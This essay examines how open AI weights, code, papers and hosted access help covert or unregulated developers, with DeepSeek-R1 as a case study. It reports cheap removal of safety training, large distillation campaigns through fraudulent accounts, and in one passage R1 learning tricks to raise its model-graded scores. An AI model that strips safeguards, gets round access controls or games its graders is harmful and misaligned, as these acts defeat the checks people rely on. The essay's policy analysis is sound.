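# How public AI models, code and research help covert or unregulated developers, and what that means for AI-based defence

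## What is published about AI, and the argument about hidden developers

The companies and universities that build artificial intelligence (AI) give away much of what they make, including downloadable models, the software that trains and runs them, and papers explaining their methods. Many also sell access to models kept on their own machines. Anyone can use this material, including people whose work regulators can't observe.

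That has become a point of dispute because there are now proposals to slow AI down. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed a delay in training and called for guardrails, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei had already urged a slowdown in a September essay. Critics worry that a slowdown would not reach hidden developers, who would go on learning from what is already public. When those developers' systems surfaced, defenders would have less of an AI advantage over them than they might have had without the slowdown.

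### How developers make a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength. The weights are the numbers that set those strengths, and they start out more or less random. The developer feeds the network enormous amounts of text, images or other data, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error in the network's output. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this first stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. People usually call this computing power "compute" and measure it in operations, chips or chip-hours. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

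The money spent on training a model produces a file of numbers that can be copied at almost no cost. Someone who downloads the file avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for the chips to run the model. Newer "reasoning" models need more chips because they work through intermediate steps before they answer.

Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training that slightly changes a model's weights using narrower data. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. Anyone who has the weights can also use it to weaken those refusals. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, put the price of removing a model's safety training at under $200, and point to "badLlama", a version of Meta's Llama model without the original safeguards. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*,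 cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while adapting it for a harmless purpose. Removing refusals only exposes abilities the model already has, while adding new ones takes data, skill and more compute.

### Four things a developer can make public

**Weights.** An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download, run and modify. Users can reach a closed model only through an interface that its developer controls. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that the important difference is what the developer can still do after release. The developer of a closed model can update filters, watch for misuse, cut off a customer or shut the model down, but can do none of this once the weights are public. Hosting sites can delete a file, which stops casual users, but Bengio and colleagues note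 that a motivated person can find or keep another copy.

**Code.** Some code only runs a finished model. Other developers can learn more from training code, because it records how the original developer processed the data and which settings it chose. Meta released the code for running Llama but not the code for training it.

**Papers** carry algorithmic insight, meaning methods and design knowledge that make a model more capable or cheaper to build. The transformer, the design behind most of today's leading models, became public through a paper. Such a paper is of little use to a group without chips, but a group with plenty of them may find it more useful than any model or code it could download.

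**Hosted access.** A chatbot or programming interface lets outsiders use a model without giving them its weights. A developer can still train its own model on the answers, a technique known as distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic alleged that the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had drawn more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it says the laboratories went through resellers, who spread the traffic over large networks of accounts. Answers are hardly "public" if the model's owner forbids this use of them, but any service open to ordinary customers is exposed to it.

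The public stock consists of weights, code and papers that have already been released. Later rules cannot withdraw them, whereas a company or a government can close hosted access at any time. Followers, meaning developers who reach a capability after someone else has, also learn through channels that are not public. ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis, *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, mentions spies, smuggled chips and ideas that leak from San Francisco house parties. Rules about publication do not affect these channels. The most valuable would be theft of a closed model's weights, but as of December 2025 Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case.

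Most open-weight models are not open source by the standard of the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, though people often call them that. Its definition for AI requires that everyone be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. The developer must therefore supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled outsider to build something close to the original. The data may stay private where the law prevents sharing, as with medical records. Volunteers tested existing models against the definition, and the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* lists the results, with the warning that they are not certifications. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because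 they lacked components or had incompatible terms. The terms for Llama 3.2, for example, bar companies with more than 700 million monthly users from using it unless Meta gives them a licence.

The licence hardly matters to a hidden developer. Özcan and colleagues mention the allegation that Chinese military users adapted Meta's models although the licence explicitly prohibited it. The missing code and data matter more. Nobel and colleagues argue that outsiders who have only the weights can adjust a model but can't redesign it or train a larger successor, so even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have got from Llama 2 to Llama 3. That seems right about the weights alone, but a developer who also reads the papers and trains new models on the downloaded model's answers is better placed than that engineer.

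### Covert and unregulated

Discussions of this subject tend not to distinguish covert developers from unregulated ones. An AI project is covert if someone conceals its existence or scale from the people responsible for overseeing it. A developer is unregulated, whether hidden or not, if the rules in question do not apply to it or nobody enforces them against it. The answers to "covert from whom?" and "unregulated by which rule?" differ considerably across four cases, so both questions always need to be asked.

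In a statement on open weights that Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei suggested that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and its security ministry. A state's secret military programme is known to its own government, which may be its only overseer. Strictly, the programme is covert only if that government has accepted limits that outsiders check, under a treaty for instance, and hides the work from the inspectors. Otherwise it is an unregulated programme, hidden from rivals who have no right to inspect it. Rivals know equally little in either case, but inspectors can demand access, whereas rivals have to rely on spying.

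A criminal group that fine-tunes a downloaded model for breaking into computers is covert by any definition. Many laws apply to it, but enforcement fails because nobody can watch what people do with model weights on their own machines. Because the group starts from a model someone else released, it needs little compute but is unlikely to get far beyond that model's capabilities.

A company in a country with no relevant law is unregulated but need not be covert. It can advertise, recruit and publish its prices, and foreign regulators can see the work they are failing to stop. Nora Belrose's 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire* predicted that a pause in Western countries would send the least safety-conscious researchers to such companies, often without leaving home. It also predicted that illegal laboratories would operate inside the pausing countries and rent training hardware abroad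 to avoid detection.

Chinese laboratories that publish their models, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba's Qwen team, operate openly and are subject to Chinese law. China's 2023 measures on generative AI cover both open and closed models, though according to Özcan and colleagues they deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, with less on testing for unexpected behaviour. These laboratories count as unregulated when the standard is an American limit on training.

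Most of the evidence about followers comes from this last case, because outsiders can measure what these laboratories release. ChinaTalk estimates that they trail the frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time, by around half a year. Expecting a hidden project to keep up as well is an inference, and probably a generous one. A firm that works in the open can hire by reputation, rent chips at scale, learn from paying customers and exchange ideas with neighbouring firms, and a hidden project loses some of each advantage. A powerful state might make up for the loss by drafting the staff and machines of its open firms, but a criminal group could not.

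### The argument

With these terms in place, the worry about hidden developers comes down to four premises:

1. Public materials teach outsiders to build capable AI.
2. A hidden project can use those materials with resources it can plausibly obtain.
3. Rules slow or close the visible developers more than the hidden ones.
4. Defence against a hidden project's AI depends on holding an AI advantage over it.

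*Conclusion:* hidden development that arrives later, after a spell of such rules, meets weaker defence.

If a hidden project gains a dangerous ability later, the extra time should by itself help defenders, as long as their AI keeps improving. The argument therefore holds only if the rules reverse that benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the visible laboratories would develop a new ability to find software flaws in January, and that a hidden project would match it the following January. Defenders would have twelve months to find and repair the flaws first. This is an example of defensive AI, which means AI used to prevent, detect or repair harm, and the twelve months are a simple form of what the literature calls an adaptation buffer. Now suppose that a rule delays the visible laboratories by eight months and the hidden project by two. The hidden project gets the dangerous ability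 two months later, but the defenders' head start falls from twelve months to six.

That example depends on the gap between eight and two, and the first premise suggests the gap could be smaller. If a hidden project relies on what the visible laboratories release, slowing those laboratories also slows the hidden project, and its delay may be close to theirs. It can still use what is already public, but new material appears more slowly. ChinaTalk makes this point about Chinese firms, which it compares to cyclists riding in the leader's slipstream, and concludes that an American slowdown is more compatible with keeping the lead than many people think. The more a hidden project depends on public materials, the weaker the argument that rules would leave it largely unaffected.

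The argument also has to hold for the same hidden developer throughout, and it is easy to switch developers partway without noticing. Premise 2 looks safe for a criminal gang, since fine-tuning a downloaded model is cheap, but defenders would hardly struggle to keep an AI advantage over a gang with a modified public model. They would struggle against a secret state programme, but such a programme might not be able to gather the chips and people it needs without anyone noticing.

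Premise 3 combines two claims, one about slowing laboratories and one about withholding open models. In the first, a government caps laboratories' compute or pauses large training runs, for example, and the frontier advances less quickly. *AI pause will likely backfire* considers this version. It predicts that countries would sign a treaty and covertly carry on, and that enforcement would get harder every year as training hardware becomes cheaper and smaller. In the second, laboratories may train as fast as they like but stop publishing weights. Either policy can exist without the other, and they can also be mixed, as in a rule that makes laboratories hold finished models back for months of safety testing while they carry on building the next ones.

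A slowdown means that some models do not exist yet for anyone, including defenders. Under withholding, the models exist, but their owners decide whether defenders can use them and for what. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, describes a 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Hugging Face first turned to a commercial frontier model, but the model's safety guardrails interfered, so it switched to an open Chinese model, which worked. CEPA reads this as a warning against rules that keep useful models from defenders. In the statement on open weights, Amodei doubts that broad access helps defenders more than attackers and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) uses an economic model of open-weight release to examine whether attackers or defenders lose more time.

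Each version therefore needs its own test. If Chinese laboratories would fall well behind without new American models to distil, that is evidence against the slowing version. It is much weaker evidence against the withholding version, because even if publishing weights were banned, laboratories could still distil closed models through paid access. The Hugging Face episode gives some support to the withholding version but is irrelevant to how fast anyone should train models.

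## What developers learn from public weights, code, papers and model outputs

Premise 1 is that outsiders learn to build capable AI from public materials. How much they learn depends on the material and on what they already have. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025 with a paper on how it was made. DeepSeek is an open firm with a lot of chips, so any conclusions about covert projects from this case are inferences.

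### Weights

A developer who downloads a model's weights skips pre-training, the most expensive stage. DeepSeek made R1 by further training a base model called DeepSeek-V3-Base. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of that further training at $294,000, assuming that each chip rents for $2 an hour. For the base model, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, gives DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for the computing in the final training run, which excludes earlier research and trial runs. The report also cites analysts who think DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. Someone who downloads V3-Base and repeats the further training therefore pays about a twentieth of what DeepSeek paid for the two final runs, and a much smaller share of what it spent in total to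 develop R1. They can also skip the further training by downloading R1's own weights, which are free.

Developers can also use model weights to make training data and do research. DeepSeek used its older models this way throughout the R1 project. DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote programs that generated test cases for programming problems, and DeepSeek-V3 checked answers against reference solutions and rewrote the new model's messy reasoning to make it readable. Human annotators still checked much of the output. DeepSeek built these models itself, but anyone with a comparable open-weight model can use it in the same ways.

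Outsiders can also study the internals of an open-weight model. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note that R1's release made independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. Rivals can study the model in the same way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them, which slightly weakens the claim by Nobel and colleagues that people who have only the weights can't redesign a model.

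The weights do not include the training data or a record of how the developer produced them. Large models are also awkward to run. R1 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), and DeepSeek's example instructions for running it are written for 16 specialised chips. *The best Chinese open-weight models*, a December 2025 survey from Understanding AI, mentions someone who ran a compressed version of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, a still larger model, on a personal computer. It produced half a token per second, where a token is a word or part of one.

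A downloaded model may also contain something its maker planted. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who follows open models closely, thinks Chinese open models are probably safe. But as Understanding AI explains, current techniques can't rule out tampering without access to the training data. A secret military programme that built on a rival country's model would have more reason to worry about this than a company would.

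### Code

DeepSeek released code for running R1, and its paper describes the training system in prose. One part of the system generates practice answers, two more score them (one with other models, one with fixed rules), and a fourth updates the weights. Each part frees its chip memory when it finishes so the next can use it. A competent team could build a similar system from the description, but with working code it could skip the building and much of the debugging.

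No developer has to write all its software from scratch, though. DeepSeek used vLLM, an open-source program for running language models efficiently, to generate practice answers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that most AI development relies on open-source software. A hidden project can download the same programs without telling anyone how it will use them.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also observe that large, complex systems are harder to steal than simple ideas. A person can memorise an idea, but a complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. If that is right, published code helps followers most with the knowledge they would otherwise find hardest to get.

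A project still has to adapt public code to its own machines, and the code can contain hidden dangers. The specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even weak attackers could plant malicious components in open-source software. A hidden project that builds on public software runs the same risk as other users, but it can hardly ask the maintainers for help when something looks wrong.

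### Papers

Most obviously, developers learn methods from papers. The methods Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe include improvements to initial training, such as the transformer, techniques applied to a finished base model, such as training on human preferences, and ways of running a model more cheaply or getting better answers out of it. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power that language models needed for a given level of performance roughly halved every eight months because of better methods. For a project with few chips, the techniques for improving a finished model matter most. They are relatively cheap and simple to apply, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think they could let small teams, or even individuals, get much more out of a public base model.

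Papers sometimes also report failures, which can save a follower a lot of computing. DeepSeek first tried R1's training method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but it failed because the answers became repetitive as they grew longer. The method began to work at 32 billion. DeepSeek also tried rewarding the model for each correct step instead of for the final answer, but steps were hard to define and harder to check, and models learn to exploit that kind of scoring. A search technique inspired by the Go-playing program AlphaGo also did badly, because there are far more ways to continue a sentence than a board game. Guo and colleagues add that these approaches might still work for someone else.

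Whenever a laboratory demonstrates a new ability, other developers learn that it is possible, even if the laboratory publishes nothing. OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the concept of reasoning models as an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. It is hard to tell how much o1's existence helped DeepSeek, but a team that knows a goal is achievable can commit its chips with much less risk of wasting them.

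### How DeepSeek made R1

DeepSeek had pre-trained V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, mostly Chinese and English. The company first turned it into an experimental model, R1-Zero, using only reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for solving problems. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program compared final answers in mathematics with the known solution and ran coding answers against a set of tests. The training also rewarded the model for setting out its work in the right format, but did not grade the reasoning itself.

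The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others to the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. $A_i$ determines how strongly the training pushes the model towards that answer or away from it. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0 (ignoring the reward for format), the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an $A_i$ of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Other terms in the full formula stop any single update from changing the model too much. If the model gets a question right all 16 times, or wrong all 16 times, the rewards are all the same and the model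 learns nothing from that question. The developer therefore needs questions that are hard for the model but that it can sometimes answer correctly.

PPO, an older algorithm that many laboratories use, needs a second model, usually about as big as the one being trained, to predict how well an answer will turn out. GRPO instead uses the average score of a group of answers, which saves memory and computing.

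During this training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers got longer, and it more often checked and corrected earlier steps, although DeepSeek had given it no worked examples to imitate at this stage. However, it mixed Chinese and English within answers and performed poorly at writing and general questions. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained on a few thousand readable examples and then did more reinforcement learning. It next fine-tuned the base model on about 800,000 examples, most of them correct solutions generated by an intermediate version, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning that also covered helpfulness and safety.

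R1 matched o1 in mathematics but trailed it on graduate-level science questions and was well behind on short factual questions, scoring 30.1% against 47.0%. Because training data may include old competition problems, DeepSeek also tested R1 on the 2025 AIME, which took place after R1 was trained. R1 solved 75% and o1 solved 80%.

DeepSeek then fine-tuned six smaller models, four versions of Alibaba's Qwen and two of Meta's Llama, on the same 800,000 examples. For comparison, it trained one of the Qwen models with a long course of reinforcement learning instead. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on the 2024 AIME, on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and on LiveCodeBench (programming contests). The o1 scores are OpenAI's own, since DeepSeek had difficulty accessing the model from mainland China.

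| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 79.2 | 75.7 | 63.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters, trained on R1's examples | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters, trained on R1's examples | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI, not a reasoning model) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

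Training the 32-billion-parameter model to imitate R1 worked far better than having it practise independently, and took much less computing. In the table, the smallest model beat GPT-4o only in competition mathematics and was far worse in science and programming, although Guo and colleagues call it remarkable that a model of this size could surpass the best closed models. Training on R1's examples had given it one strong skill but little general ability.

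If the visible laboratories slowed down, a follower who relies on imitation would run out of better models to copy. One who uses reinforcement learning could still improve a model at mathematics and programming, given hard questions with checkable answers, a good base model and enough chips. How far this could go is uncertain. Guo and colleagues believe that much of R1's ability was already latent in V3-Base, and they expect further advances to need stronger base models as well as more reinforcement learning. The method is also weak where no program can check the answer, as in essay writing. For such tasks DeepSeek had to use another model to score the answers, and it kept that part of the training short because R1 began to learn tricks that raised its scores.

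Guo and colleagues list follow-up work on the method by Hugging Face and two other groups, and their own experiments with Qwen had already shown that it works on another company's base model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), since updated, sets out R1's training stage by stage, so newcomers to the field can now learn the outline from a review article. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who reviewed the R1 paper for Nature, told Science News in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers* that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", which lets others verify and improve the algorithms. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek added technical details in response to the reviewers' comments, including the kinds of data it had trained on.

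Using the method takes fewer resources than reproducing R1 at full size. DeepSeek trained R1 on 512 Nvidia H800 chips for nearly twelve days, when it already had V3-Base and had run preparatory experiments on a smaller model.

### Later open releases

R1 set off a wave of open-weight releases, most of them Chinese. They have given followers two things that R1 did not. One is models that can work as agents. According to Lambert, Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was among the first open-weight models that could make several hundred tool calls in a row, for example to search for information or run programs.

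Strong models also now come in much smaller sizes. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis combines several tests into an Intelligence Index. In Understanding AI's survey, an updated R1 from May 2025 with 685 billion parameters scored 52 on the index. By October, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and an OpenAI model with about 20 billion, released openly in August, had matched that score. Kimi K2 Thinking scored higher, at 67.

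By September 2026 the trend had gone further, to judge by FuneralAI, a humorous Chinese blog about the AI industry that ChinaTalk republished in translation. The blog rates Qwen 3.8 27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, level with Claude Opus 4.6, which it describes as the strongest model of six months earlier. Hobbyists run the Qwen model on ordinary graphics cards, and one did so with a modified card for a little over 3,000 yuan (roughly $400). But the blog puts the largest open models, Moonshot's K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, a full generation behind Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released in June.

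Benchmark scores probably overstate what the small models can do. The OpenAI model that tied with R1 answered only 6.7% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro got about 70%. When the OpenAI model didn't know an answer, it almost always made one up. A hidden group could get good reasoning and coding from such a model, but would need another source of reliable specialist knowledge.

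The companies also choose what to release, so a follower who relies on open weights gets only the models they publish. In 2025 Alibaba released Qwen models at almost every size but kept the weights of the largest, Qwen3-Max, private.

### Distillation

DeepSeek distilled its own model, R1, when it trained the small Qwen and Llama models on R1's examples, and R1's licence lets others do the same. The disputes are about closed models, whose owners forbid distillation. Unlike learning from open materials, distilling a closed model requires continuing access, which the owner can charge for or cut off. The owner can also hide the model's intermediate reasoning, which leaves the follower less to imitate. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples averaged more than 5,000 tokens each, most of them reasoning.

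A hidden project does not have to do any of this itself. If an open developer distils a closed model and publishes the resulting weights, some of the closed model's ability becomes publicly available.

Distillation can also happen by accident. Guo and colleagues say they trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately use other models' outputs. But they found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and they accept that V3-Base may have gained knowledge from them indirectly. To check that the reasoning in R1-Zero didn't come from copying o1, they repeated the reinforcement learning on a small Qwen mathematics model that predated o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own tuned version. This is good evidence that the method works without copying o1's reasoning, though text from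 earlier OpenAI models could still have been in the training data.

In 2026 the debate shifted to deliberate, large-scale copying. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February, then made a bigger accusation in a letter to American senators dated June 10. According to Reuters, which saw the letter, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of holding more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. The questions focused on software engineering and on agentic reasoning, in which a model works through a task of many steps, according to TNW's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Anthropic argued that distillation would help China reach the abilities of Anthropic's advanced Mythos Preview model sooner. Kundu's *Anthropic accuses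 China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* reports that the letter also alleged complicity by the Chinese government.

Those figures work out at an average of about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day, which a busy programmer might easily send. Some accounts may have been much busier, but a company would probably struggle to pick out accounts with average use one at a time. The total is 36 times the number of examples that DeepSeek used for its small models, although not every exchange would have produced a usable example.

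Alibaba gave no immediate comment to Reuters and had not replied to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when it published its own story. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, instead quote Tian Feng, former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian attributes the accusation to American anxiety about losing technological dominance, calls it an attempt to "kick away the ladder", and says that distillation is common across the industry. Distillation is common, as R1 shows, but that does not answer the charge about fraudulent accounts, and Tian does not speak for Alibaba. FuneralAI is more open about the general practice, mentioning in passing that developers reach Claude through resellers, called "transfer stations", to improve their benchmark scores, and that something is always lost in the copying.

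Anthropic's counts measure what the accounts collected, but not how much any Chinese model improved as a result. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the matter. DeepSeek's experiment with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model makes a large benefit plausible, but DeepSeek had complete reasoning from a model it could query as often as it liked.

The American government's most drastic step on access since then was against Anthropic itself. Two days after the letter's date, the Commerce Department restricted the company's Mythos and Fable models over fears that China and other blacklisted countries would use them, and Anthropic switched off public access to both worldwide, Kundu reports. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) says they returned on July 1. The timing does not prove that the letter prompted the restriction.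 Later in July, Amodei was still asking for government action against distillation. TNW's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that he does not think any one firm can stop it through enforcement alone, because a company can often identify the accounts only after they have extracted a great deal.

### What developers keep to themselves

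Open materials mostly help developers repeat what others have already done. They contain much less information about the leading laboratories' current work, and they omit some details even of published work.

Training data is the most obvious gap in what developers publish. DeepSeek describes V3-Base's data sources in general terms and says that in mathematics alone it removed about six million texts that might have contained test questions, but nobody could rebuild the collection from that description. DeepSeek also says it is releasing the data it used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the paper has "xxx" where the web address should be. Casper and colleagues find that developers' documentation often omits how much data they filtered out and how much computing the filtering took. Other developers can use the complete data-preparation methods that some research groups have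 published, but the leading laboratories' own methods may be better.

The leading laboratories also have unpublished methods, and their staff have practical experience that would be hard to write down. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied how a laboratory could protect this sort of knowledge. They held a workshop in May 2025 and gathered views from 20 specialists in AI research and security, ten of whom took part remotely. They explain that the same training recipe may exist as code, as an internal document and as something its developers know. Some of what developers know is tacit knowledge, meaning skill they haven't put into words, such as a sense of which warning signs matter in a long training run.

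How easily an insight leaks depends on its size, how many employees need it, where they keep it, and whether outsiders can detect it from the product. Being valuable does little to protect an insight from leaking. The central idea of the transformer is small enough to pass on in a conversation, and workshop participants confirmed that insights of that importance could leak in a phone call or at a party.

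The report lists 44 ways of getting at such knowledge. Most also apply to stealing weights, but six are particular to insights, including learning from former employees, drawing current ones out in conversation and looking over someone's shoulder at a screen. The specialists worried most about people, especially employees who reveal things by accident. They also mentioned internal coding assistants, which may show one team's work to another team that isn't allowed to see it. These are judgements about what an attacker could do, so they don't show how much followers have already learned this way.

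Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a laboratory that has found a much cheaper way to train its models. A researcher on the data team asks about it. In a company with no internal barriers, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At the strictest of their report's five security levels, the researcher doesn't know who works on training. An administrator passes on the question, two people write a summary that leaves out the recipe, a security officer checks it, and someone carries it over by hand. Measures like these might be needed to stop a determined state, but they would slow research badly, and most companies have good reason to adopt much weaker ones. A covert project would face the same trade-off, since it has to keep its own secrets while trying to catch up.

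Stolen weights give a thief one model to use immediately, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief later builds. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training on human preferences, which made chatbots much better at following instructions. Someone who stole that technique before it was published would not have gained a working model, but could have applied it to each new one. The advantage lasts until others find the same method or a better one, which may take weeks or years.

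A stolen recipe, like a published paper, is of little use to a group without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a thief who lacks these could still sell the recipe to someone who has them.

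## How far followers trail the frontier, and why

Developers of open-weight models are the easiest followers to measure, because anyone can test what they release. Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. This lag is the time between a capability first appearing in a frontier model and appearing in a follower's. Testers can also measure how much better the frontier model is on a given day, and that difference can grow even while the lag shrinks.

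Suppose, with invented numbers, that the frontier gains one point a month on some test and a follower trails by eight months. The follower's score is then eight points lower. Now the frontier speeds up to three points a month, and the follower cuts its lag to four months. It has halved the lag, but its score is now twelve points lower. Roughly,

$$\text{difference in ability} \approx \text{frontier's monthly gain} \times \text{lag in months}$$

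The gap in ability can also widen suddenly with a single release. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6, compared with 157.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. That release widened Moonshot's gap with OpenAI by about a quarter when measured by score, but by only three days when measured in time.

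Both measures matter to the argument about hidden developers. The time defenders have to repair software depends on the lag. Premise 4, that defence depends on holding an AI advantage, concerns the difference in ability on the day a hidden project's system appears.

### Why followers rarely draw level

Followers keep reaching the frontier's old position without reaching its current one, and a simple economic model explains why. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start from the falling cost of training a model to a fixed level. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program that classified 93% of the images in ImageNet, a standard test collection, correctly. By 2021 it cost $5. Chips had come to do more operations per dollar, and better algorithms needed fewer operations. The model combines the two:

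$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

A developer invests $i$ dollars. The function $f_h$ turns dollars into operations, and $f_a$ turns operations into performance, $p$. Both functions improve over time. As they improve, a given level of performance takes less money, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given sum also buys higher performance, which they call the performance effect.

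If efficiency improves tenfold, a developer with $100 million can train a model that used to cost $1 billion. But a developer with $1 billion can then train one that would have cost $10 billion, so the poorer developer is still behind. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect dangerous capabilities to appear first among the biggest spenders and spread to others later.

Followers can catch up on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget hardly helps. In other fields the leaders' advantage may grow, because they have raised their spending faster than everyone else and can keep their discoveries secret. A leader can remove the cost barrier for followers by publishing its model's weights.

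Pilz and colleagues model an AI system's ability as depending mainly on compute, and they assume that developers have enough data. They acknowledge that training a large model also takes talented engineers, so a rich but inexperienced project may do worse than its budget suggests.

### What publication contributes

In the basic version of the model, every developer benefits equally from better methods. In practice, a follower benefits from a new method only if someone publishes or leaks it, or the follower works it out independently.

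The table starts with a capability that first costs $100 million and assumes that two rates of improvement continue. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, which is about 1.4-fold a year.

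| What the follower benefits from | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Better hardware only, because methods stay secret | $71 million | $51 million |
| Better methods only | $17 million | $2.8 million |
| Both | $12 million | $1.4 million |

Followers can buy better chips whether or not anyone publishes, so the first and last rows make the fairest comparison. After two years, a follower without the new methods pays 36 times as much for the leader's original model as one who has them. A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would need about 13 months to afford that model with both better hardware and the new methods, and nearly seven years with better hardware alone.

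These figures probably exaggerate the effect of publication. The sixfold rate is higher than older estimates. If the compute needed halves every eight months, as it did for language models between 2012 and 2023, better methods alone would cut the cost to about $35 million after one year and $12.5 million after two. Complete secrecy is also unlikely. Followers do their own research, and DeepSeek published a reasoning model four months after OpenAI announced its first. A hidden project that started after a ban on publication would still have every method published before the ban and would miss only later ones.

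Some followers have caught up faster than shared methods alone would explain. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, and that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴, roughly an eleventh as many, to train Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on Epoch's index against GPT-5's 150.0, a difference well within the margin of error. If better methods reduce the compute needed sixfold a year, they would have reduced it by a factor of about 2.3 in that time, leaving a factor of about five unexplained.

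Distillation, unusually good engineering at Moonshot, and tuning the model to well-known benchmarks might each account for some of it. The estimate for GPT-5 could also be wrong, since Epoch labels it speculative. But if the numbers are even roughly right, a follower's spending on compute is a poor guide to how far behind it will be.

### Measurements of the lag

Testers measure a lag by finding the latest frontier model that the follower can match and counting the months since its release. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, and the difference in ability averaged 8 points.

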